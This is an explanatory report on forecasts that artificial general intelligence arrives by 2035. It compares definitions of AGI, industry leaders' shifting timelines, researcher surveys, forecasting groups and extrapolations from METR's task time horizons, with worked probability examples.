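# Forecasts of AGI by 2035 and the singularity as a limit on prediction

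## What a forecast of AGI by 2035 says

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is artificial intelligence that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. It is called "general" to distinguish it from systems such as AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go but could do nothing else. Several of the largest AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, aim to build AGI, and people inside and outside those companies have for years forecast when it will arrive. Some industry leaders have said it is about ten years away, which would be around 2035.

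The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge described the singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which our present models of the future fail. If he was right, a person could correctly forecast the date of AGI and still have no idea what the world would look like a few years later.

### Where forecasters set the bar

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant machines usable in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in 2001 and suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title. In a Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg recalled that he had meant it as the name of a field of study. People online soon began asking when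 AGI would arrive. Answering that question requires a definition, but there has never been an agreed one. When one person tells Legg that AGI is three years away and another says fifteen or twenty, he often finds that they are using the word differently, and in some cases he agrees with what they expect to happen.

Legg sets a low threshold, which he calls minimal AGI: an artificial agent that can do at least the cognitive things people can typically do. He would test for it in two stages. First, the system attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and failing any of them disqualifies it. Then a team of people with full access to the system's internals gets a month or two to find an ordinary cognitive task it cannot do. If they find none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

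Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, use nearly the same bar, the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They point out that because current models already outdo humans in many respects, the first system to clear the bar everywhere will be far above it on many tasks. Under this kind of definition, a system is limited by its weakest ability. Burnell and colleagues make this explicit by splitting cognition into ten faculties, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and asking what share of a sample of adults with at least a secondary education the system outperforms in each. They think a machine that beats nearly everyone in nine faculties but falls below the median in the tenth would still struggle with some real-world work.

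*A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and its tests are adapted from those psychologists use on people. AI systems of 2025 did not pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that they were strong on knowledge but weak on some basic cognitive abilities, especially the long-term storage of memories. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sets a higher standard. He told an interviewer for CMSWire that AGI must show all the cognitive capabilities humans have, "and I mean all", up to the highest levels.

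Another kind of bar measures AI against a particular job. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This bar is very high but rather narrow, since a system could meet it and still be bad at other jobs, such as practising law. The authors, members of a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, care about it because AI that does AI research can speed up other advances in AI. The group treats a separate milestone as AGI, "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is a system better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

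Transformative AGI is the most demanding of the common definitions. It means AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. A system that outperformed every expert but cost ten thousand dollars an hour to run would meet most of the definitions above but not this one. The same is true of a cheap system with gaps in what it could do. How much delay the cost condition adds depends on how fast costs fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a system a thousand times too expensive would need about five years to become affordable, which is half the span of a ten-year forecast.

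Superintelligence is a step beyond AGI and means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which it would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. Legg admits that every definition of superintelligence he has tried has had some significant problem.

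These differences limit how forecasts can be compared. A milestone can never be more probable by a given date than an easier one it includes, so a person could put minimal AGI by 2035 at 90% and transformative AGI by 2035 at 20% without contradiction. A headline that gave only one of these numbers would make that person sound like an enthusiast or a sceptic. Forecasters also date different kinds of events. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing at thezvi in November 2026, distinguishes the time until a system with certain abilities exists, the time until it has some effect in the physical world, and the time after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome.

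### AI in December 2026

Current AI systems perform far above the median human at some tasks and below at others. Genewein and colleagues list among AI achievements a proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time, a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI has also begun to speed up its own development. The independent evaluator METR recently estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it historically did, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. But in April 2026 Hassabis named memory, consistent reasoning and continuous learning from experience as unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's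 *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have claimed that AGI has already arrived, but Legg called that premature in September, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

### A spread of dates and three ways to sum it up

Nearly all forecasters spread their probability over many dates, including some probability that AGI arrives in the distant future or never. People then summarize this distribution with one of at least three numbers. The most likely year is the year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The ten-year probability is the chance that AGI arrives within ten years of the forecast.

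A simple example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose that AGI has the same chance *p* of arriving in each year, provided it has not arrived already. The chance that it does not arrive in the next *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that it does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 6.7%, the chance that AGI does not arrive within ten years is 0.933¹⁰, or almost exactly one half, so the chance that it does is also about 50%. The table gives the same calculation for a much lower and a much higher *p*, with all periods counted from the end of 2026.

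| Chance each year | Most likely year | Median | By the end of 2035 | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2027 | 2095 | 9% | 10% |
| 6.7% | 2027 | end of 2036 | 46% | 50% |
| 20% | 2027 | early 2030 | 87% | 89% |

The most likely year is 2027 in every row. AGI can arrive in a given year only if it hasn't arrived earlier, so under a constant yearly chance each year is slightly less likely than the one before. With a yearly chance of 6.7%, the probabilities for 2027, 2028 and 2029 are 6.7%, 6.3% and 5.8%. Someone who thinks AGI probably won't arrive by 2090 and someone who expects it within about three years could therefore both name 2027 as the most likely year. At the top end, large increases in the yearly chance raise the ten-year probability only modestly, and going from 89% to 99% would take a yearly chance of about 37%.

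Newspapers have tripped over this. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress. One of its authors, Daniel Kokotajlo, had by then moved his median to 2028, but the group kept the story centred on 2027 because that was still his most likely year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. When the group brought out a new model some months later, several papers set the old most likely year beside the new medians or other middle estimates. That made the forecasters' change of mind look bigger than it was, as AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained. Kokotajlo's median had in fact slipped from 2028 to the end of 2030. (It has since come back: in November 2026 he and his co-authors all expected their Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027.)

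The same post has an example of how a median and a probability can give different impressions of one forecast. In July 2022 another member of the group, Eli Lifland, put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 20% and his median at about 2050. "AGI around 2050" and "a one in five chance of AGI within fourteen years" both describe that forecast fairly, but they would probably lead a government to do different things. Lifland's forecast has since become much earlier, and he is one of the co-authors who now expect the automated researcher in 2027.

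Real spreads are seldom as regular as the one in the table. A constant chance suits somebody who thinks the missing ideas might turn up in any year. Somebody who is extrapolating a trend will give the next year or two a small chance, concentrate probability around the date when the trend reaches the required level, and leave a long tail in case the trend slows. The range of likely dates matters as much as its midpoint, because small differences in a growth rate compound. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Hardware improves about 1.5 times a year, spending on it grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times as efficient. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI needed a million times today's effective compute. At tenfold a year that would take six years, to the end of 2032. If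 spending stopped growing, the other two factors would give growth of about 4.5 times a year, and the wait would be a little over nine years, into 2036. Changing one assumption about investment therefore moves the date past 2035. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues warn that a mean or median may not be very informative for a decision-maker.

Forecasts also come with conditions, which people tend to leave out when quoting them. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They expect the automated researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development substantially. In the same post, they urge the industry to do so. If companies or governments followed that advice and there were no such researcher by the start of 2028, the forecast would not have been wrong.

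### "Ten years away" and "by 2035"

In 2025, "ten years away" meant 2035, but as of December 2026 it means 2036. The end of 2035 is now nine years away, and at a yearly chance of 6.7%, the probability of AGI by then is about 46%, compared with 50% over ten years. "By 2035" is also ambiguous, since it can mean before 2035 begins, which leaves only eight years and a probability of 43%.

The gap widens as time passes. If a forecaster keeps estimating a 6.7% chance of AGI each year and none arrives, at the end of 2030 they will still see an even chance of AGI within ten years, but their probability of AGI by the end of 2035 will have dropped to 29%. At the end of 2034, it will be 6.7%. A forecast with a fixed date can prove false on a known day, but a forecaster can repeat "ten years away" every year without contradicting themselves, so a listener who wants to check it has to write down when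 they said it.

Writing a forecast as a calendar date also shows which way the forecaster has moved. Someone who says "ten years" in 2025 and again in 2026 has moved the date a year later, perhaps without noticing. Hassabis has moved his forecast earlier, from five to ten years in December 2025 (2030–2035) to two to three years in October 2026 (2028–2029).

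## Industry leaders who said ten years

Hassabis is one of several prominent people in the AI industry who have put AGI about ten years away. Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, did so in 2023, and Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who helped found OpenAI, did so in 2025. Robin Li, who runs the Chinese search company Baidu, thought it would take longer, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made looser statements about the same period. Hassabis and Son have since named earlier dates. Karpathy has reversed himself on one of his main reasons but does not seem to have given a new date.

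| Speaker | When | Forecast | Calendar date | What would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son | 2017 | thirty years | about 2047 | computers that surpass human intelligence |
| Son | October 2023 | within ten years | by 2033 | AI ten times as intelligent as all humans together |
| Li | May 2024 | more than ten years | after 2034 | AI as smart as a human |
| Son | June 2024 | three to five years | 2027–2029 | AGI |
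| Altman | September 2024 | "a few thousand days" | about 2030–2032 | superintelligence |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | about a decade | about 2035 | AI that can do any economically valuable task, physical work aside |
| Hassabis | January 2026 | five to ten years | 2031–2036 | AI with all human cognitive abilities, and physical skill too |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 | AGI |
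| Hassabis | October 2026 | two to three years | 2028–2029 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities |

### Masayoshi Son

In 2017 Son told audiences that computers would overtake human intelligence in about thirty years. In October 2023 he cut that to ten. Bridge, in *SoftBank CEO Son says artificial general intelligence will come within 10 years*, called this the first timeline Son had given, overlooking the one from 2017. Son also said he thought he was the only person who believed AGI would come within a decade, but as Taylor (2023) pointed out in *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*, Elon Musk had already warned that AI "vastly smarter" than any human could arrive as early as 2025.

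Son also used "AGI" to mean AI ten times as intelligent as all of humanity put together, which most people would call superintelligence. According to Taylor, he expected it by 2030. He reserved "superintelligence" for something 10,000 times as intelligent as humans, which he expected in twenty years. Nobody has a scale for measuring such multiples of intelligence, so it is hard to see how anyone could check either forecast. His reasons were that generative AI had already passed humans in certain areas and that AI was now teaching itself. Both are reasons to think that machines can surpass people, but they give little basis for predicting when.

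In June 2024 Son said AGI would take three to five years and that superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than humans would exist by 2035. His new date for superintelligence was eight years earlier than the one he had given about eight months before. He told SoftBank's shareholders that he was born to bring about this superintelligence and that all his earlier investments had been a warm-up (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*).

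In 2026 Son spoke about what AI will do and what it will cost. In June he assured shareholders that superintelligence would not replace humans and would be "a colleague and a partner", according to Bloomberg's *Masayoshi Son Calls AI Bubble Talk an ‘Insult,’ Delays Retiring* (2026). A few weeks later he told a SoftBank conference that the age of humans as the highest life form would end, and that by 2040 there would be 100 trillion AI agents making their own decisions. Nairametrics' *AI will require $5 trillion in annual investment by 2040* (2026) also reports that he put the necessary investment at $5 trillion a year, without saying how he got the figure. He called that a rounding error if AI revenue reaches 20% of world GDP. At today's world output of roughly $120 trillion, that revenue would be about $24 trillion, and the investment would be about a fifth of it.

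Neither speech, as reported, included a new date for AGI. The window he gave in 2024 opens in mid-2027, so people will soon be able to test his forecast if they can agree on what he meant.

### Demis Hassabis

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. In August 2025 he expected AGI in five to ten years, "possibly the lower end of that", according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*. He explained why in a conversation that December, covered in Chinese by 鉅亨網's *Google DeepMind執行長：5到10年AGI將至、衝擊力將是工業革命10倍*. He said AI systems were brilliant at some things and poor at others, and could not keep learning after training. He thought half of the remaining progress would come from scaling (applying known methods with more computing power and data) and half from new ideas. Scaling was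 bringing diminishing returns, but he had not seen progress from it stop. If human-written text ran short, AI could generate its own training data in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

That mixture may explain why his range was so wide, since a company can plan its scaling years ahead but can't know when it will have a new idea.

Hassabis repeated the forecast at Davos in January 2026. When an interviewer asked about Altman's suggestion that AGI had already been achieved, he rejected it and said that AGI should not become a marketing term. Marcus (2026) quotes the answer at length in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. Hassabis said AGI should be able to come up with a new theory of physics, as Einstein did, or a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and should also have the kind of physical skill that athletes have. He thought existing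 systems were "nowhere near" this.

By the end of May, Hassabis was predicting AGI in 2030, plus or minus a year. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* attributes the change to his growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He pointed to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, compared the January and May statements and said he agreed entirely with the January one, as he expected no AGI this decade.

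In January, the earliest date in Hassabis's range was 2031. In October he said two to three years, which made the latest date 2029, so the two ranges do not overlap. The midpoint moved from the middle of 2033 to the spring of 2029, a shift of more than four years in nine months. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when they learn something new, but if their ranges are wide enough, a new range should rarely fall entirely outside the old one. Either 2026 brought very unusual evidence, which is quite plausible given what AI did that year, or the January range was too narrow. If it was too narrow, the October range, which is only a year wide, is probably too narrow as well.

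A lower bar for AGI could explain some of the shift. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) gives a definition that covers human cognitive abilities and leaves out the athletes. But Hassabis still requires invention. He proposes training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) describes a version with knowledge up to 1901 and Einstein's discoveries of 1905. A system could be AGI in Legg's minimal sense and still fail this test badly, since most people would fail it too.

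### Andrej Karpathy

Karpathy led the computer vision work behind Tesla's self-driving system from 2017 to 2022. He gave his forecast in October 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He defines AGI as a system that can do any economically valuable task as well as a human or better, which he says was the definition in use when OpenAI began. He was willing to leave out physical work but called this a major concession, because he guessed that only 10% to 20% of the economy is work a person could do from home.

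*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the full interview that Patel published, is mostly about why agents could not yet replace an employee or an intern. One obstacle was the lack of continual learning. A language model's lasting knowledge sits in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During a conversation it also has a context window, which works rather like short-term memory. When the next conversation starts, the window is empty and the weights haven't changed. Karpathy contrasted this with sleep, during which people seem to turn some of the day's experience into lasting memory. Models had no equivalent, so an AI intern would start each day with no memory of the days before. Patel suggested that the ability might emerge by itself if companies trained models over many sessions at a time, but Karpathy wasn't convinced.

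Another obstacle was using a computer the way an office worker does. Karpathy had tried this years earlier at OpenAI, with an agent meant to operate web pages by keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys more or less at random and earned a reward so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. He concluded that the field had tried to build complete agents too early, before it had language models to base them on. Even with language models, he thought programming was a favourable case, because code is text and programmers already have tools that display every change, whereas slides are visual and no comparable tool would show what an agent had altered.

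Reliability was another problem. Karpathy calls improving it a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and in his experience each new nine takes about as much work as the last. Even the small gains from later nines matter a great deal in long tasks. If a job has 100 steps and every step has to succeed, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step it finishes 90% of the time, and at 99.99% it finishes 99% of the time.

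Karpathy estimated that five years of work at Tesla added two or three nines of reliability. At that rate, each nine takes 1.7 to 2.5 years, and a system that had one nine and needed five would take seven to ten years to get there. Karpathy did not make this calculation, but it shows how someone with his experience could arrive at a decade. The calculation doesn't hold if AI starts doing the engineering, because each nine would then take less time. Many jobs also don't need five nines, a level of reliability that few interns reach.

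Karpathy learned to distrust demonstrations from his experience with self-driving cars. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself in 1986, and around 2014 a Waymo car gave Karpathy a flawless ride around Palo Alto. He thought then that the technology was nearly ready, but in October 2025 he still did not consider it finished. Patel objected that much of that time had gone into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply, and that copying software is far cheaper than building cars. Karpathy agreed about the cost but doubted the rest. He argued that mistakes in important software can be as serious as mistakes on the road, such as when they expose the personal data of millions of people.

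He had another reason for thinking AGI would take longer than others expected, though it has held up least well. He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a small chatbot from scratch, and coding agents had been little help. They kept trying to put back a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own. They were good at code that is common on the internet but bad at code nobody had written before. Because AI research consists of writing new code, he doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development.

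This explains why he expected a long wait, but not why he expected ten years rather than five or twenty. When Patel pressed him, he said he was relying on intuition from about fifteen years of watching other people's predictions. To him the problems seemed hard but solvable, and on average it "just feels like a decade".

Within three months Karpathy had changed his mind about the agents. He wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November, but in December agents wrote 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He thought the agents had crossed a threshold of coherence that month. In February he said an agent had built a video dashboard for his home cameras in half an hour, a job that would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. By March he had not written a line of code in months, according to Ma's *OpenAI cofounder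 says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* (2026). That month he also let an agent work overnight on a training program, the kind of work he had said agents were bad at. It found improvements he had missed in months of tuning the program by hand, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research*.

In May 2026 Karpathy joined Anthropic, where his job is to use the company's AI, Claude, to speed up research on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text (Alberto 2026, *Andrej Karpathy Joins Anthropic*). By October he was writing that the most advanced systems could do in weeks what had taken some of the most experienced professionals years, and that a few people were feeling "the vertigo of the curve going vertical" (quoted in Business Today, *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents*).

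Karpathy gave no date for AGI in any of these statements, though in March he did describe an automated workflow from an evening's programming as "what post-agi feels like". His "ten years" forecast is therefore what he thought in October 2025. He could still consistently hold that view, because his definition of AGI covers every kind of digital work, and he said in March that models were worse at anything "softer", meaning work whose results are hard to measure. In February he thought that agents still needed human judgement and taste. But the weakness of coding agents, which he had given as a reason for his long forecast, no longer supports it.

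### Sam Altman and Robin Li

Altman has said a good deal about the mid-2030s but has not quite forecast AGI for 2035. In May 2023 he and two OpenAI colleagues wrote that AI might conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. In a September 2024 essay, *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" but might take longer. Two thousand days from then would be March 2030, and three thousand would be December 2032. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, he wrote that by 2035 anyone should be able to call on as much intellectual capacity as everybody in the world had in 2025. That forecast is about what ordinary people will have access to, and it implies that AGI will arrive some time earlier.

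By the end of 2025, Altman had more or less dropped the question of when AGI would arrive. His interviewer told Hassabis at Davos that Altman found AGI too poorly defined and wished people could agree that it had "whooshed by" and move on to superintelligence. This changes what Altman is forecasting more than it revises his earlier forecast.

Li told a conference in Paris in May 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away, and noted that other people were saying two or five years.

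### How much their word is worth

Leaders of AI companies see new systems months before the public does, and Karpathy's experience suggests this is an advantage. When he called agents useless in an October 2025 interview, he was running an education start-up and relying on public tools. He changed his mind after the release of two models that winter, Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026). The companies that made them had very probably begun testing them by the time of the interview, so their staff had less reason to be surprised.

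But seeing models a few months early helps little with a ten-year forecast. That forecast depends on whether problems such as continual learning will take two years or ten to solve, and insiders have little more than judgement to go on. They also disagree with one another. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AI would outdo nearly everyone at nearly everything within two or three years, according to Free Press Journal. A year later Hassabis, whose view of the technology was presumably as good, was still saying five to ten. Different definitions explain some of that gap, but it would be smaller if access to unreleased systems settled the question.

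The obvious reason to distrust these forecasts is money. SoftBank has committed about $65 billion to OpenAI and owns roughly 90% of the chip designer Arm, so Son has a large financial stake in the idea that AI will be enormous and soon. OpenAI raises money on the same expectation. In May 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also leads, raised $2.1 billion. Karpathy told Patel that a lot of the talk of very fast progress was "honestly just fundraising". Son's record fits this suspicion best. He has moved his predicted dates earlier as his bets have grown, and his past technology predictions are mixed. Bridge considers him largely right about the mobile internet and wrong about the Internet of Things.

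Financial interest can explain a long forecast as well as a short one, so knowing about it does not help a listener decide how far to correct either. An incentive to raise money should produce early dates, yet several of the forecasts here were later than those of rivals. If Hassabis had only wanted to excite investors in January 2026, he could have said three years, as others were doing. But financial interest could plausibly explain the later dates too. Alphabet can pay for DeepMind out of its own profits, so Hassabis had less need to impress anyone. A company whose rival hints that it has already built AGI also has an interest in saying that AGI is far away, and Baidu, which was behind the leading American companies, had an interest in a long race.

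Karpathy reversed himself on coding agents by January 2026 and joined Anthropic in May, so the job cannot have caused the reversal, though he has since spoken as an employee of an AI company. Hassabis took years off his forecast between January and May. Isomorphic's funding arrived in May, but a drug company's prospects depend little on whether AGI comes in 2030 or 2033. New evidence about agents seems to explain both changes better than the job or the funding does. Hassabis did admit to another motive, telling Axios that he had used "a little bit provocative" language so that governments and economists would start preparing. He was talking about his wording, not his dates, but wanting people to hurry also gives him a reason to mention the early end of a range.

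Self-selection is harder to detect, because it requires no dishonesty. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join AI companies. Suppose half of all well-informed people expect AGI within fifteen years and half expect it later, and the first group is four times as likely to go into the industry. Then 80% of the people inside will expect AGI within fifteen years, even though they know nothing that the others don't. Agreement among AI executives is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. But self-selection can't explain why the same people change their dates, and some doubters join the industry too. Ege Erdil co-founded a start-up that aims to automate work, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Full automation is a demanding standard, and Erdil also sees a chance of around 20% that an intelligence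 explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029.

Checking how shorter-term forecasts turned out can help readers decide how much to discount these. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, marks as missed Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025, Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of code, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most attention-getting predictions, which makes its sample harsh, and its two grades don't separate near misses from larger ones. Altman was off by months if Karpathy is right that coding agents began to work in December 2025.

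Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several groups' forecasts with the past eighteen months and finds that company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. When they said "six months", six to eighteen months would have been a good estimate. Stretching Hassabis's latest estimate of two to three years in the same way gives two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035, so even tripling his estimate puts AGI no later than 2035. Todd's rule comes from short forecasts about particular abilities and may not hold for AGI, which depends on the slowest ability to arrive.

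## Probabilities from surveys, forecasting groups and trend models

Executives' dates rest largely on personal judgement. Others have sought a firmer basis by polling thousands of researchers, pooling the estimates of forecasters with good records, or extrapolating measured trends. Their probabilities of AGI by 2035 range from less than 10% to near certainty. Much of that range comes from how they worded the question and when they asked it. Timing matters because most forecasts made before 2026 expected slower progress than occurred that year.

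### Surveys of researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The dates are now mostly of historical interest, but the survey also tested how wording affects forecasts. The researchers asked one randomly chosen group when machines working without human help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The group's pooled answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. They asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that group gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

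Both versions of the question told people to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether anyone would use them for it. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but the researchers put it 69 years later. Different people answered the two versions, so the group's answers were inconsistent, though no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. One possible reason is that the occupations version first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made people think of hard cases. The word "task" also suggests something small and well defined.

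Linear interpolation between the survey's two dates for tasks gives about a 26% chance by 2035, while the chance for occupations is below 10%. Either figure could fairly be quoted as the survey's probability of AGI by 2035. Both versions require machines to be cheaper than people, so they are closer to transformative AGI than to Legg's minimal AGI.

The answers also changed from one survey to the next. When AI Impacts asked the same questions in 2022, the medians were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. About a year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT, the median was 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. Few of these researchers can have been reporting a forecast they had already worked out.

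The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey in its 2025 report on the future of AI research. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question had no date in it, so the result doesn't show when respondents expected AGI. A respondent could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect the missing ideas within five years, which was roughly Hassabis's position in 2025. The term "current approaches" is also hard to define, since companies keep adding new training methods to old ones.

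The Forecasting Research Institute recruited about 340 computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy researchers for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly answers new questions. In late 2025 it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked which would be closest to reality. On average, the experts gave a 23% chance to the rapid scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave 28% to the slow scenario, in which AI is little more than a useful assistant. The rapid scenario is close to AGI, and the chance of reaching that scenario by 2035 would presumably be well above 23%.

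All of these numbers are probably too low by now. When Todd compared forecasts with the past eighteen months of progress, he found that AI experts had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The general public and superforecasters (the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) did worse. Todd's own forecasts of what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 also turned out too cautious, even though critics had accused him in March 2025 of believing industry hype because he saw a significant chance of AGI by 2030.

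### Forecasting groups

The website Metaculus lets anyone forecast and combines the answers into a community estimate. Its best-known AGI question is when somebody will announce a system that passes four tests. The system must pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, do well on exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car. In 2020 the community's median forecast was about fifty years away. By early 2025 it was 2031, and around the end of that year it had moved later, to about 2033, which still implied a better than even chance by 2035. The robot test makes this standard harder to meet than most, since a system could do all the thinking required of an AGI and still fail for lack of dexterity.

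Samotsvety, a small team that has won forecasting competitions, estimated a 32% chance of AGI by 2042 in September 2022. A few months later, it estimated 28% by 2030 and 50% by 2041. A straight line between those two estimates gives about 38% by 2035. Its definition of AGI also used a conversation test, with a very capable judge who could consult experts.

Nuño Sempere, a co-founder of Samotsvety, later helped start Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for global catastrophes. In November 2026 Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). If the yearly chance is constant, a median at the end of 2028 implies a probability of about 96% by the end of 2035. A forecaster who expects AI by 2028 because of current trends would probably give a lower figure, to allow for the chance that those trends break.

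It is unclear how much extra trust these groups deserve. Their track records come mostly from questions that resolved within months or a couple of years, and Todd's results suggest that skill at geopolitics did not carry over to AI. Their main advantage over a survey is that they revise their forecasts often, so the latest ones reflect recent evidence.

### How a trend becomes a date

A trend model needs something to measure, and the most widely used measure is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group estimates it. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do most of them against the clock, then has each AI system try each task six times. For every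 system, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to how long people took. In simplified form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the system's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as *h*. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

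In March 2025 METR found that the 50% horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, reaching around 50 minutes. In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems on a revised set of tasks, and most of the new figures fell within the old margins of error. A post written soon afterwards, *METR Time Horizons*, put recent growth at tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the old rate. It suggested a median of three years to AGI, but predicted that growth would slow again once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

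The forecaster then has to choose a horizon, *H*, that will count as AGI. If today's horizon is *h*₀ and the doubling time is *D*, the wait is *D* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀). A reasonable starting point is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). If AGI means a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 167, which takes 7.4 doublings. The wait is then 52 months if each doubling takes seven months, which puts AGI in mid-2030, or 30 months if each takes four, which puts it in mid-2028.

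The table varies both choices. Its slowest rate, one doubling a year, is well below any rate METR has measured and represents the case where the trend slows.

| Horizon that counts as AGI | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | spring 2027 | spring 2028 | late 2029 |
| One year of work (2,000 hours) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | mid-2033 |
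| A hundred years of work (200,000 hours) | late 2030 | spring 2034 | early 2040 |

Only one of the nine dates falls after 2035. Raising the threshold from a month of work to a century of work adds only about ten doublings.

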